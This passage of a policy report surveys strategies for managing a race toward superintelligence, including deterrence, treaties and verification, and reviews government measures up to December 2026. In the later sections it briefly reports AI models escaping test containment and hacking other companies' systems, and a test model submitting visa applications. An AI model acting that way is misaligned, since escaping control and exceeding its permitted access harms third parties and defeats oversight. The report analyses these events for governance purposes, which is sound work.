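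AGI Rideout aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down, so it appeals to a government that doubts both decisive advantage and arms control. Much of the work it requires would also be useful under other strategies. But it does little about AI that escapes human control, and its military side depends on countering weapons that nobody has seen yet, perhaps in less time than an ordinary defence programme takes.

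### Can a state suppress rival programmes?

RAND's Deterrence strategy requires the United States to stop its own most advanced development and to stop everyone else's, by force if necessary. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that would let countries keep developing AI as long as none tried to dominate the others. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works as follows:

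1. A state considers using AI to gain dominance over its rivals.
2. The rivals fear that it will succeed, or that it will lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.
3. They threaten to sabotage the project, with measures that range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.
4. The state expects to lose the project and does not make the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues think mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because a large AI project is fairly easy to sabotage. They would combine it with measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and with investment in AI for the economy and the armed forces. MAIM does not require rivals to trust each other, and it could also work for a state that is behind, since damaging a data centre is easier than building a better AI system.

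Critics of deterrence doubt that states would know when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a training run that might lead to dominance looks much like any other. As an invented example, suppose that one rival project in twenty is close to a dangerous breakthrough, and that intelligence agencies detect 90% of the dangerous projects but also wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would correctly identify 45 and wrongly accuse 95. A state that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

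Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to MAIM for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr later warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with growing paranoia. Mazarr also doubts that a threat to bomb a rival's data centres is credible. Carrying it out against a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war, and a government might well refuse to take that risk on the strength of an ambiguous report. A government that failed to carry out such a threat once would find it hard to deter anyone afterwards.

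Defenders of MAIM can reply that rivals will consider sabotage whether or not anyone makes it a doctrine, so they should at least tell each other what would provoke it. That is a good argument for direct communication between governments, but a weaker one for promising to attack. Mazarr instead proposes restraint, assurance and resilience, and treats the danger as a matter of degree rather than a single critical moment.

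The AI Futures Project's Plan B shows how a strategy of sabotage might develop. The United States merges its leading companies' work into one project under the president and disrupts China's programme to gain time for safety research. In the story, cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president faces pressure either to hand control to AI systems or to escalate towards war. Hamamoto reports that the project's writers have "complicated feelings" about this plan. The plan might gain more time than a voluntary slowdown by one company, but a government could also sabotage its rival and then not slow down itself.

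### When does shared danger favour restraint?

If a state can neither win safely nor stop its rivals by force, it has to ask whether they might restrain themselves. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In Root's version, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other.

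Root then adds new "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes competition fiercer. The effect of repetition is surprising, because it often helps players cooperate by letting them punish a cheat in the next round. But a state that gains a large enough lead by cheating may have little to fear from later punishment. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes risks that build up for both sides, such as misaligned AI, misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.

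Invented payoffs can show how this works. "Competing" means racing and sabotaging the other side. Each country that competes adds a chance *p* of a catastrophe that lowers each country's payoff by 50 units, so if both compete, the chance is about 2*p*. The first payoff in each cell of the middle column belongs to the country that competes.

| Added risk *p* | Both hold back | One competes, one holds back | Both compete |
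|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |
| 3% | 3, 3 | 2.5, −1.5 | −1, −1 |
| 5% | 3, 3 | 1.5, −2.5 | −3, −3 |

With no risk of catastrophe, the choice between competing and holding back is a prisoner's dilemma. By competing, a country gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival competes.

At 3%, a country does best by matching its rival's choice. Holding back yields 3 rather than 2.5 if the rival also holds back, but −1.5 rather than −1 if the rival competes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will go after hares if they expect the others to leave. Holding back has the higher expected payoff if a country thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same, so an inspection system that raised this estimate from 40% to 60% would change the decision.

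If the risk is 5%, each country does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. Each would therefore stop without a treaty if its leaders believed the risk was that high. The thresholds in this example are 2% and 4%.

The result also depends on how the risks combine. One reckless programme may be as dangerous as two, because a single misaligned superintelligence is enough to kill everyone. Suppose the total risk is 5% whether one country competes or both do. A country whose rival competes then gets −2.5 by holding back and −0.5 by competing, so it competes, since its restraint would no longer make anyone safer. Holding back is still the best response to a rival that holds back, so the game remains a stag hunt however great the danger becomes. In that case, fear of catastrophe alone will not stop a race, and each side also needs evidence that the other is stopping.

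*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* criticises the common assumption that each side prefers to build superintelligence whatever the other does. The criticism is sound if the danger is high enough, but leaders act on the danger they perceive. Another model, from RAND, treats accelerating as a trade-off between the perceived gains from being first and the perceived risks. In the example above, if Washington believed *p* was 5% and Beijing believed it was 1%, Beijing would compete even though Washington held back. Shared evidence about the risks can therefore matter as much as inspections.

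### A draft treaty to halt development

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns of extinction from superintelligence, have drafted an international agreement to prevent its premature development. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban research that could lead to superintelligence. People could keep using today's AI applications. The restrictions would last until development could go ahead without catastrophic risk.

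The draft treaty sets its limits in training compute, which is easier to monitor than software. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that frontier AI requires enormous computing resources and that large-scale development is detectable. Training compute has doubled about every six months for a decade. But a fixed compute limit permits more capable models each year as algorithms improve, so the treaty has to restrict algorithmic research as well as chips.

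Countries would need to know where the chips are and how their owners use them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways of locating them. Inspectors could start visiting data centres at once, but they would need access. Chips could instead report their own location, but they would need built-in technical mechanisms to do so. Checking how owners use the chips is harder. The draft's *Article VII* warns that current remote monitoring probably has security flaws that owners could exploit, so verification might need a continuous presence on site. It also warns that checks will become more expensive, and perhaps impossible, if AI advances much further before an agreement begins.

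The drafters acknowledge that their treaty has serious drawbacks. It would require countries to forgo useful AI capabilities, end the American lead, and impose losses on industry and financial markets. Inspections could reveal sensitive information. The powers needed for enforcement could help an authoritarian government, although the drafters think this danger is greater under present trends. They accept these drawbacks because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is very small would reasonably reject the treaty.

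### Plan A

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes an agreement to continue AI development slowly. The agreement rests on four principles: take as much time as safety requires, publish almost all AI research, let many companies and countries catch up, and keep progress reversible. In the scenario, developers pause in 2035 with AI that matches the best human experts, and resume work toward superintelligence in 2040.

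The agreement begins with a count of the world's chips. According to Hamamoto, companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) must declare them first. Within a year, the count covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute. Training stops during this period, while engineers equip data centres so that they can serve customers but not train new models. The AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

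Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the project expects to find 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% is still a lot of computing power. In the scenario, 0.001% of world compute is about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which puts the world total at about 280 million and the missing 1.5% at 4.2 million. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a training run might use 40%. A secret project that gathered a tenth of the missing chips in one place could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about a week. Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year needed less computation than that.

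The project argues that training one model is not enough to overtake everyone else. A secret effort would also need compute to run experiments and large numbers of AI researchers, while its rivals worked openly with nearly all the world's chips. The project calculates that a country using hidden chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The agreement would become unsafe much sooner if better algorithms let a small, secret effort catch up.

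Another danger is that the agreement ends after countries have built many more data centres, making the next race faster than the one they stopped. Kokotajlo wants the parties to destroy the new computing power if this happens. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each side could seize or destroy the other's. Like MAIM, this relies on a threat to hardware, but the parties would accept the threat in advance and choose sites that make it possible. A country might refuse to put billions of dollars' worth of chips within reach of a rival's army.

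Arms control has a mixed record. Alexander points out that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine and the last of the treaties expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A treaty on AI would also stop working once technical advances let people train dangerous AI on a university's computers.

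### Plans B, C, D and S

The AI Futures Project compares Plan A with other courses the United States could take. Greenblatt (2025) had earlier used letters to name plans ranging from strong international cooperation to almost no safety effort. Hamamoto reports Eli Lifland's estimates for the 2026 versions of the plans. The estimates assume that the United States attempts each plan from early 2029. "Takeoff" is the time between AI that can automate programming and AI that could take control of the world.

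| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Writers' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and use the time for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company slows down | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
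| D: race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Plan S halts frontier development indefinitely, and Lifland gives no comparable figures for it.

These are judgements by people who favour Plan A. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B, C and D. The writers disagree widely about racing. Kokotajlo gives it a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover, and Greenblatt gives it 55%. Larsen (2026) notes in *Plan A* that nobody has worked out the rival proposals as scenarios in nearly as much depth. More work might reveal flaws in those proposals or suggest improvements.

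The chance of avoiding a takeover also depends on what happens if a government tries a plan and fails. Suppose a president can settle for Plan C or seek Plan A, and a failed attempt leads to Plan D. Lifland's figures put the chance of avoiding a takeover at 72% under Plan A, about 40% under Plan C and 25% under Plan D. Seeking Plan A is then the better choice only if the attempt has at least a 32% chance of succeeding, because 0.32 × 72% + 0.68 × 25% is about 40%. The writers' odds for Plan A are much lower than 32%, but they include the possibility that no president tries it. If Plan C would still be available after failed talks, seeking Plan A would risk much less.

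Plan C starts with such an attempt. Britain, France, India, Japan and other middle powers press for a deal that would let them have their own frontier projects, but the United States will not admit Chinese inspectors. The leading American company pauses briefly, until competitors begin to catch up. This failure is especially bad for countries that cannot win a race themselves, because they share the danger but control none of the leading systems.

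Under Plan S, governments track the chips, forbid large training runs and ban research into better algorithms, while existing models remain in use. This is simpler than Plan A because officials do not have to decide repeatedly whether the next model is safe. The AI Futures Project thinks Plan S might be better than Plan A, but fears that the deal would collapse within about a decade. By then, researchers would have learned less about aligning powerful systems than they would have under Plan A. The choice depends on how long an agreement would last and how heavily safety research relies on more capable AI.

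In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader objected that a plan to publish AI research might help someone discover an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware. The reader wanted to restrict the spread of such ideas. The project replied that Plan A slows algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant suggested restricting the supply of compute instead, which might gain 15 to 30 years while algorithms continued to improve more slowly. That would work only if new algorithms depend heavily on large experiments.

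A state could limit its own companies before reaching an agreement with its rivals. In August 2026 the project suggested that the United States might slow its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One option was to require companies to use perhaps 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for transparent safety work. Another was to allow companies to automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. The project argued that Chinese developers would also slow down, because they learn from American models and techniques. If they depend less on American work than the project thinks, the United States would lose some of its lead before getting anything in return.

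### Freedom of Action

RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy would prepare the United States to choose among the seven strategies after more of the uncertainties are resolved. RAND recommends none of the seven by itself. The government would invest in AI safety and in people's ability to keep control, develop ways to monitor AI at home and abroad, create technology to verify agreements, and modernise its security agencies. It would also write emergency plans and help citizens and companies adapt to AI.

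A government committed to Dominance would be in serious trouble if coexistence proved impossible, and one relying on a Moratorium would be exposed if China cheated without being detected. Freedom of Action reduces the damage if a government's assumptions prove wrong. Winter and Bullock apply much the same reasoning to regulation, and both approaches are weak if superintelligence arrives before the preparations are ready.

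A government can also lose options while it prepares. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one or two years to develop, so a full programme begun in December 2026 would finish between December 2027 and December 2028. Hamamoto reports that in September 2026 Kokotajlo gave about even odds that AI would automate all AI research by the end of 2028. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. A government that follows RAND's advice should therefore decide in advance what evidence would make it choose a strategy, and set a deadline for choosing. Clark compares present American policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes, and thinks it is closest to Acceleration, so the United States will follow that strategy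 by default if officials delay.

### Which early steps do several strategies share?

In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) looked for "no-regret" steps that a government could take before choosing a strategy. Some come close, but a measure that supports one strategy may weaken another.

| Early step | What it helps | What it may harm |
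|---|---|---|
| A registry of AI chips | Agreements, domestic limits, export enforcement | Security, if a rival uses the registry to find targets |
| Experts who can assess AI at home and abroad | Every strategy | Little, apart from the cost |
| Technology to verify how people use chips | Agreements | Secrecy, if the devices reveal too much |
| Hardened data centres | Racing, AGI Rideout | MAIM, which needs data centres to be vulnerable |
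| Publication of AI research | Plan A | Dominance, which needs a lead over rivals |
| Export controls on chips | Racing, Dominance, Plans B and C+ | Possibly an agreement with China |

A chip registry would be useful to governments with different aims. A government that wants to race could use it to see where smuggled chips are going, and one that wants to delay would need it before it could make credible promises. *AI 2040* starts by registering large purchases, so a first version could leave out most businesses and everyone's home computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* estimates that full Plan A-style rules would take the AI chip industry from an average level of regulation to one of the highest of any industry. The burden would fall mainly on a few large companies, although rules that later covered small collections of chips would affect many more people.

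Preparing to slow automated AI research also leaves a government several options. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that the government first specify when such research would pose severe risks. If AI crossed that threshold, companies would have incentives to shift resources to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. A government that hoped to race could prepare these rules without using them, and one that wanted an agreement could offer them to China as a first step.

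Export controls are harder to judge. By limiting China's access to advanced chips, they may extend the American lead, which helps both a government that wants to win the race and one that plans to use its lead to work on safety. They might also make China more willing to accept an agreement that kept it from falling further behind. But they give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and Chinese leaders may see them as part of an attempt at dominance.

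Export controls also encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips are among the hardest to find when an agreement begins. This may be why Kokotajlo's list of early measures includes "enforcing or repealing" export controls. If the controls are weakly enforced, China resents them but still gets the chips, and inspectors have more missing hardware to find.

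## What have governments done so far?

By December 2026, governments had done more to learn about advanced AI than to limit it. The European Union could fine developers and restrict their models, but the United States relied mainly on voluntary cooperation with AI companies. Britain and the United Nations had called for international rules, but nobody had written them yet.

Government measures can provide information about what developers are building and what has gone wrong, the capacity to act on that information, binding limits on developers, or emergency powers to act at once in a crisis. If superintelligence came within two years, only measures working by the end of 2028 would help. Measures meant for an intelligence explosion might have to work much sooner.

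### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and board oversight of frontier AI development, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026). The accord is voluntary, although Trump has called it "morally binding", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

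A few days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) says the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries are also members.

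These people already run agencies with large budgets and legal powers, so they could act on their own recommendations. But they may not agree on any. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the Cabinet factions they must reconcile as "fiercely divided". *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) points out that Trump did not say at the launch what powers the force itself would have.

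The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day term that ends around February 12, 2027. By then it is supposed to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists three subjects that the task force has asked the president's science advisers to study: the protection of computer systems and essential services, defence against biological threats and other misuse of peaceful technology, and "model control and accountability". The last is the most closely related to the danger of AI escaping human control.

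Michael's committee is to develop a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). Kupor's committee deals with critical infrastructure and Ferguson's with law enforcement. Clayton said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, and Clayton had already told an interviewer that it would prevent overregulation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

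In November the AI task force discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents. It also considered ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) describes these as possible approaches, not adopted rules. A 2015 law that protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire on December 11. If Congress let it lapse, companies would have less legal protection while the government was asking them to share more information.

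A working reporting system would be useful within two years, because incidents are already happening. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls isolating them during security tests and compromised systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face. The force's leaders have told developers that they will not tolerate delayed notification, and their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But an intelligence explosion might not look like an incident. If a company's AI suddenly did a year's research in five weeks, that would be a success for the company, and a system for reporting breaches and jailbreaks might not cover it.

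The companies may write many of the standards themselves. Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), expects Clayton to let them form a self-regulatory organisation. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a similar body for stockbrokers. Nguyen warns in the Council on Foreign Relations article that nobody will trust six companies to define safety and judge themselves. The article recommends that a national laboratory help choose what to measure, and that the organisation's members include hospitals, banks and public-interest groups.

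A federal agency oversees stockbrokers' self-regulation, and AI companies' self-regulation would need similar oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will not work without binding enforcement or federal oversight. Officials could set up a voluntary body in months, but if they had to wait for Congress to give it authority, it might still be voluntary when superintelligence arrived.

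### The June 2026 executive order

Four months before creating the force, Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with developers, which works as follows:

1. A developer asks the government to assess a model that is still under development.
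2. The NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model".
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get early access so that they can strengthen their defences.

An earlier draft had asked for up to 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The final order also bars reading its section on frontier models as permission for compulsory licensing. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray nevertheless calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release.

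The order should improve some defences. It gave officials 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. It also required the government to hire more security specialists. The lead times are short, and the work would help against both criminals who use AI and AI that acts on its own.

The order would do much less about an intelligence explosion. The tests measure hacking ability, so a model could be excellent at AI research without being covered, although a model that good at programming would probably be good at hacking too. The 30 days also come before a release to partners, and the developer may have used the model internally for months by then. If progress were ten times as fast as it is now, developers would make about ten months' worth of advances in those 30 days. If officials found something alarming, the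 order would give them no power to stop the developer.

### Pentagon planning

Congress has told the Pentagon to plan explicitly for AGI. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the defence law enacted that December, requires a committee co-chaired by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must develop policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. It must also forecast how AI could reach that level, assess what adversaries are attempting, and examine whether commanders could override AI systems.

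The law set a deadline of April 1, 2026 for creating the committee and requires it to meet at least every three months. Its report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027, more than thirteen months after the law passed, and the public will get the unclassified part. The committee's authority ends on December 31, 2027. If AI becomes able to take over AI research that year, as Lifland and colleagues expect, the committee will expire around the time the Pentagon most needs it.

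Other sections of the law cover narrower tasks. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* calls for a Pentagon team, due by June 2026, and a standard framework for assessing the department's major AI systems. Another section requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by other states, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The NSA can write guidance quickly, but companies may need much longer to secure their buildings, networks and staff against a determined foreign intelligence service.

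The armed forces are also adopting AI quickly. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The same document describes a June directive that requires agencies to update their rules on military and intelligence uses of AI. ExecutiveGov reports that agencies had 90 days to update the main policies and must then review them every year. An intelligence explosion could begin and end between two annual reviews, although that schedule suits ordinary technology.

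### Bills before Congress

The most detailed federal proposal for AGI preparedness is an amendment that Representative Pat Harrigan offered to the 2027 defence bill in June 2026. Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would create an AGI Preparedness Initiative in the Pentagon. Its staff would define several tiers of AGI by what the systems can do, rather than rely on a single disputed threshold. They would run exercises, write response plans for the crises those exercises revealed, and look for gaps in the department's legal authority and relationships with AI companies.

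RAND's players had asked for much of this. To address the shortage of experts, the amendment would also create a special hiring process and an exchange programme with AI companies, and require at least half of the technical staff to have advanced training or equivalent experience. The Pentagon would have up to 180 days to report on how it had organised the initiative and up to a year to set out how it would include the findings in military plans. If Congress enacted the amendment in December 2026, the second deadline would be December 2027.

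Some of the work under the amendment would prepare the United States to race its rivals to AGI. The Pentagon would assess whether to run its own centralised, highly secure project to build AGI, and would develop ways to exploit weaknesses in rivals' AI. An official who favours an agreement with China could support the exercises and hiring but object to these parts. The amendment would build government capacity without limiting private developers.

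Other bills concern those developers more directly. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft from early June that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. Anthropic's leaked draft would have let the government go to court to block a model. Senator Grassley's bill would protect whistleblowers. It could help soonest after enactment, while a federal framework would need an agency with staff able to apply it.

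### California and New York

State laws already bind the leading American developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They must also send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months.

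New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Both laws mainly provide information, although reporting is mandatory.

California's summaries are useful because an intelligence explosion would probably start inside a company. But the company writes the assessment itself, and three months is a long time between summaries if progress is accelerating. California's fines are also small, at up to $1 million per violation. Its strictest rules apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so each fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Neither law lets officials stop a model because it is too capable, so their main effect within two years would be to give governments earlier and better evidence for other measures.

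### The European Union's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models without further legislation. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first big test may come soon. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models.

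A formal case could show whether the law covers what companies do before they sell a model. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption exempts testing at that stage. If they are right, Europe could restrict a dangerous product but might have little power over the internal system that helped to create it. The Commission also cannot physically shut down a data centre in California. It can threaten to cut a company off from European customers. That threat is a strong incentive in normal times, but a weaker one for a company or government that expects to gain a decisive lead.

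If superintelligence came within two years, the European Commission's powers would matter most before it arrived. The Commission could demand evidence and make developers improve their safeguards. In principle it could use these powers quickly, but an investigation could still take years, as the Microsoft case did in the United States.

### Britain's call for international rules

Britain has more practical capacity to deal with frontier AI than legal power over it. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, and government departments have official scenarios to use in planning. Most of this could help immediately if superintelligence came early, because the staff and relationships are already in place. But the institute relies on developers to give it access to their models.

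On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI, and warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which the Prime Minister's Office says should cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

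In September a parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come first. A reasonable argument for this order is that the leading developers are mostly American and Chinese, and a British law could not stop them from working elsewhere. But if agreement came in late 2027, Britain would have about a year to pass and enforce a law before the end of 2028. It could save time by drafting its bill during the negotiations.

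### The United Nations, the Paris Call and China

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. If countries met that deadline, they would have the framework by November 2027 but would still need to set up the oversight. Without verification, the framework would do little to reassure two rivals that each feared the other was cheating.

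The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is further along but commits its signatories to less. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9. They agreed to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The declaration has no deadlines or common risk limits. Shared alerts could help within months if the signatories set up a system for sending them, but the declaration cannot restrain an AI race because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign it.

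China also has binding rules. Since August 2023, companies have had to undergo security assessments and register their algorithms if they offer the Chinese public generative AI services that can influence public opinion. The rules exempt organisations that develop such systems without offering them to the public. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and the government published an action plan for global AI governance. A Chinese safety framework from that September discusses the danger of losing control of AI, but it is guidance rather than law.

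China can therefore act quickly against a public chatbot, but these rules do not cover a secret or purely internal project. China's stated interest in global governance gives other governments something to negotiate about, though it does not show that China would accept inspectors or limits on training.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it provides | Lead time | Likely effect if superintelligence came by the end of 2028 |
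|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Working until about February 12, 2027 | Information | 120 days for its report, longer for any new law | Faster warning of incidents, if companies cooperate |
| June 2026 order | In force, voluntary for developers | Information and capacity | 30 to 60 days to set up, then up to 30 days per model | Better cyber defences, but no power to stop a model |
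| AI Futures Steering Committee | Required by law until the end of 2027 | Capacity | Over 13 months from enactment to report | Better military planning, if the Pentagon acts on the report |
| AGI preparedness amendment | Proposed in June 2026 | Capacity, including emergency plans | Up to a year after enactment | Possibly useful plans by the end of 2027 |
| California and New York laws | California's in force, New York's due in January 2027 | Information, with small fines | 24 hours to 15 days for incident reports | Earlier evidence for other governments |
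| EU AI Act | In force | Information and binding limits | Powers available now, but cases may take years | Pressure on developers that sell in Europe |
| UK AI Security Institute | Working | Information and capacity | Already available | Tests and advice, while developers grant access |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed | Possibly information and oversight | 2027 for talks, then time to carry it out | Depends on whether it has binding terms |
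| UN framework | Proposed | Not yet settled | One year to agree, then time to set up oversight | Little, unless work on oversight starts early |
| Paris Call | Signed, voluntary | Information | No deadline | Some shared warnings |
| Chinese rules on public AI services | In force | Binding limits | Already available | Control of public services, not of internal research |

The binding measures in the table mostly apply when a company offers a model to users. Reporting rules also cover some of what companies do internally, but none of these measures gives an authority a clear power to halt internal AI research if it becomes too fast or too dangerous.

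### Plans for an AI emergency

A government that discovered an escaped AI system would need to know who may order a data centre to disconnect, how to reach the centre's operators at night and which foreign officials to call. The June order, section 1535 and the California and New York laws do not specify any of this, although California's emergency services office will receive some of the reports that could reveal a crisis. Governments may have classified plans, but companies and foreign governments cannot rehearse plans they have not seen.

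In January 2025, after an exercise with AI companies, the American government published a playbook to help companies and agencies share information about cyber incidents involving AI. This would be valuable at the start of an emergency, but sharing information would not by itself contain a system that copies itself between countries.

Harrigan's amendment comes closest to requiring the missing plan. It would have the Pentagon plan how to coordinate with AI developers, operators of large computing clusters and other officials during an acute crisis. The Pentagon could begin this without waiting for Congress. A first version, listing telephone numbers, legal authorities and facilities, might take only weeks, and the Pentagon could then run an exercise to find its flaws.

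Without such preparation, a president would probably fall back on general emergency powers that Congress wrote for wars or foreign threats. Those powers might be enough to seize a building or cut off a network, but officials and companies could lose days arguing about whether they applied. They can also be abused, as Winter and Bullock's account of the dispute with Anthropic illustrates. A narrow law passed beforehand could specify who may order a shutdown, for how long and on what evidence, and require a court to review the order within days.
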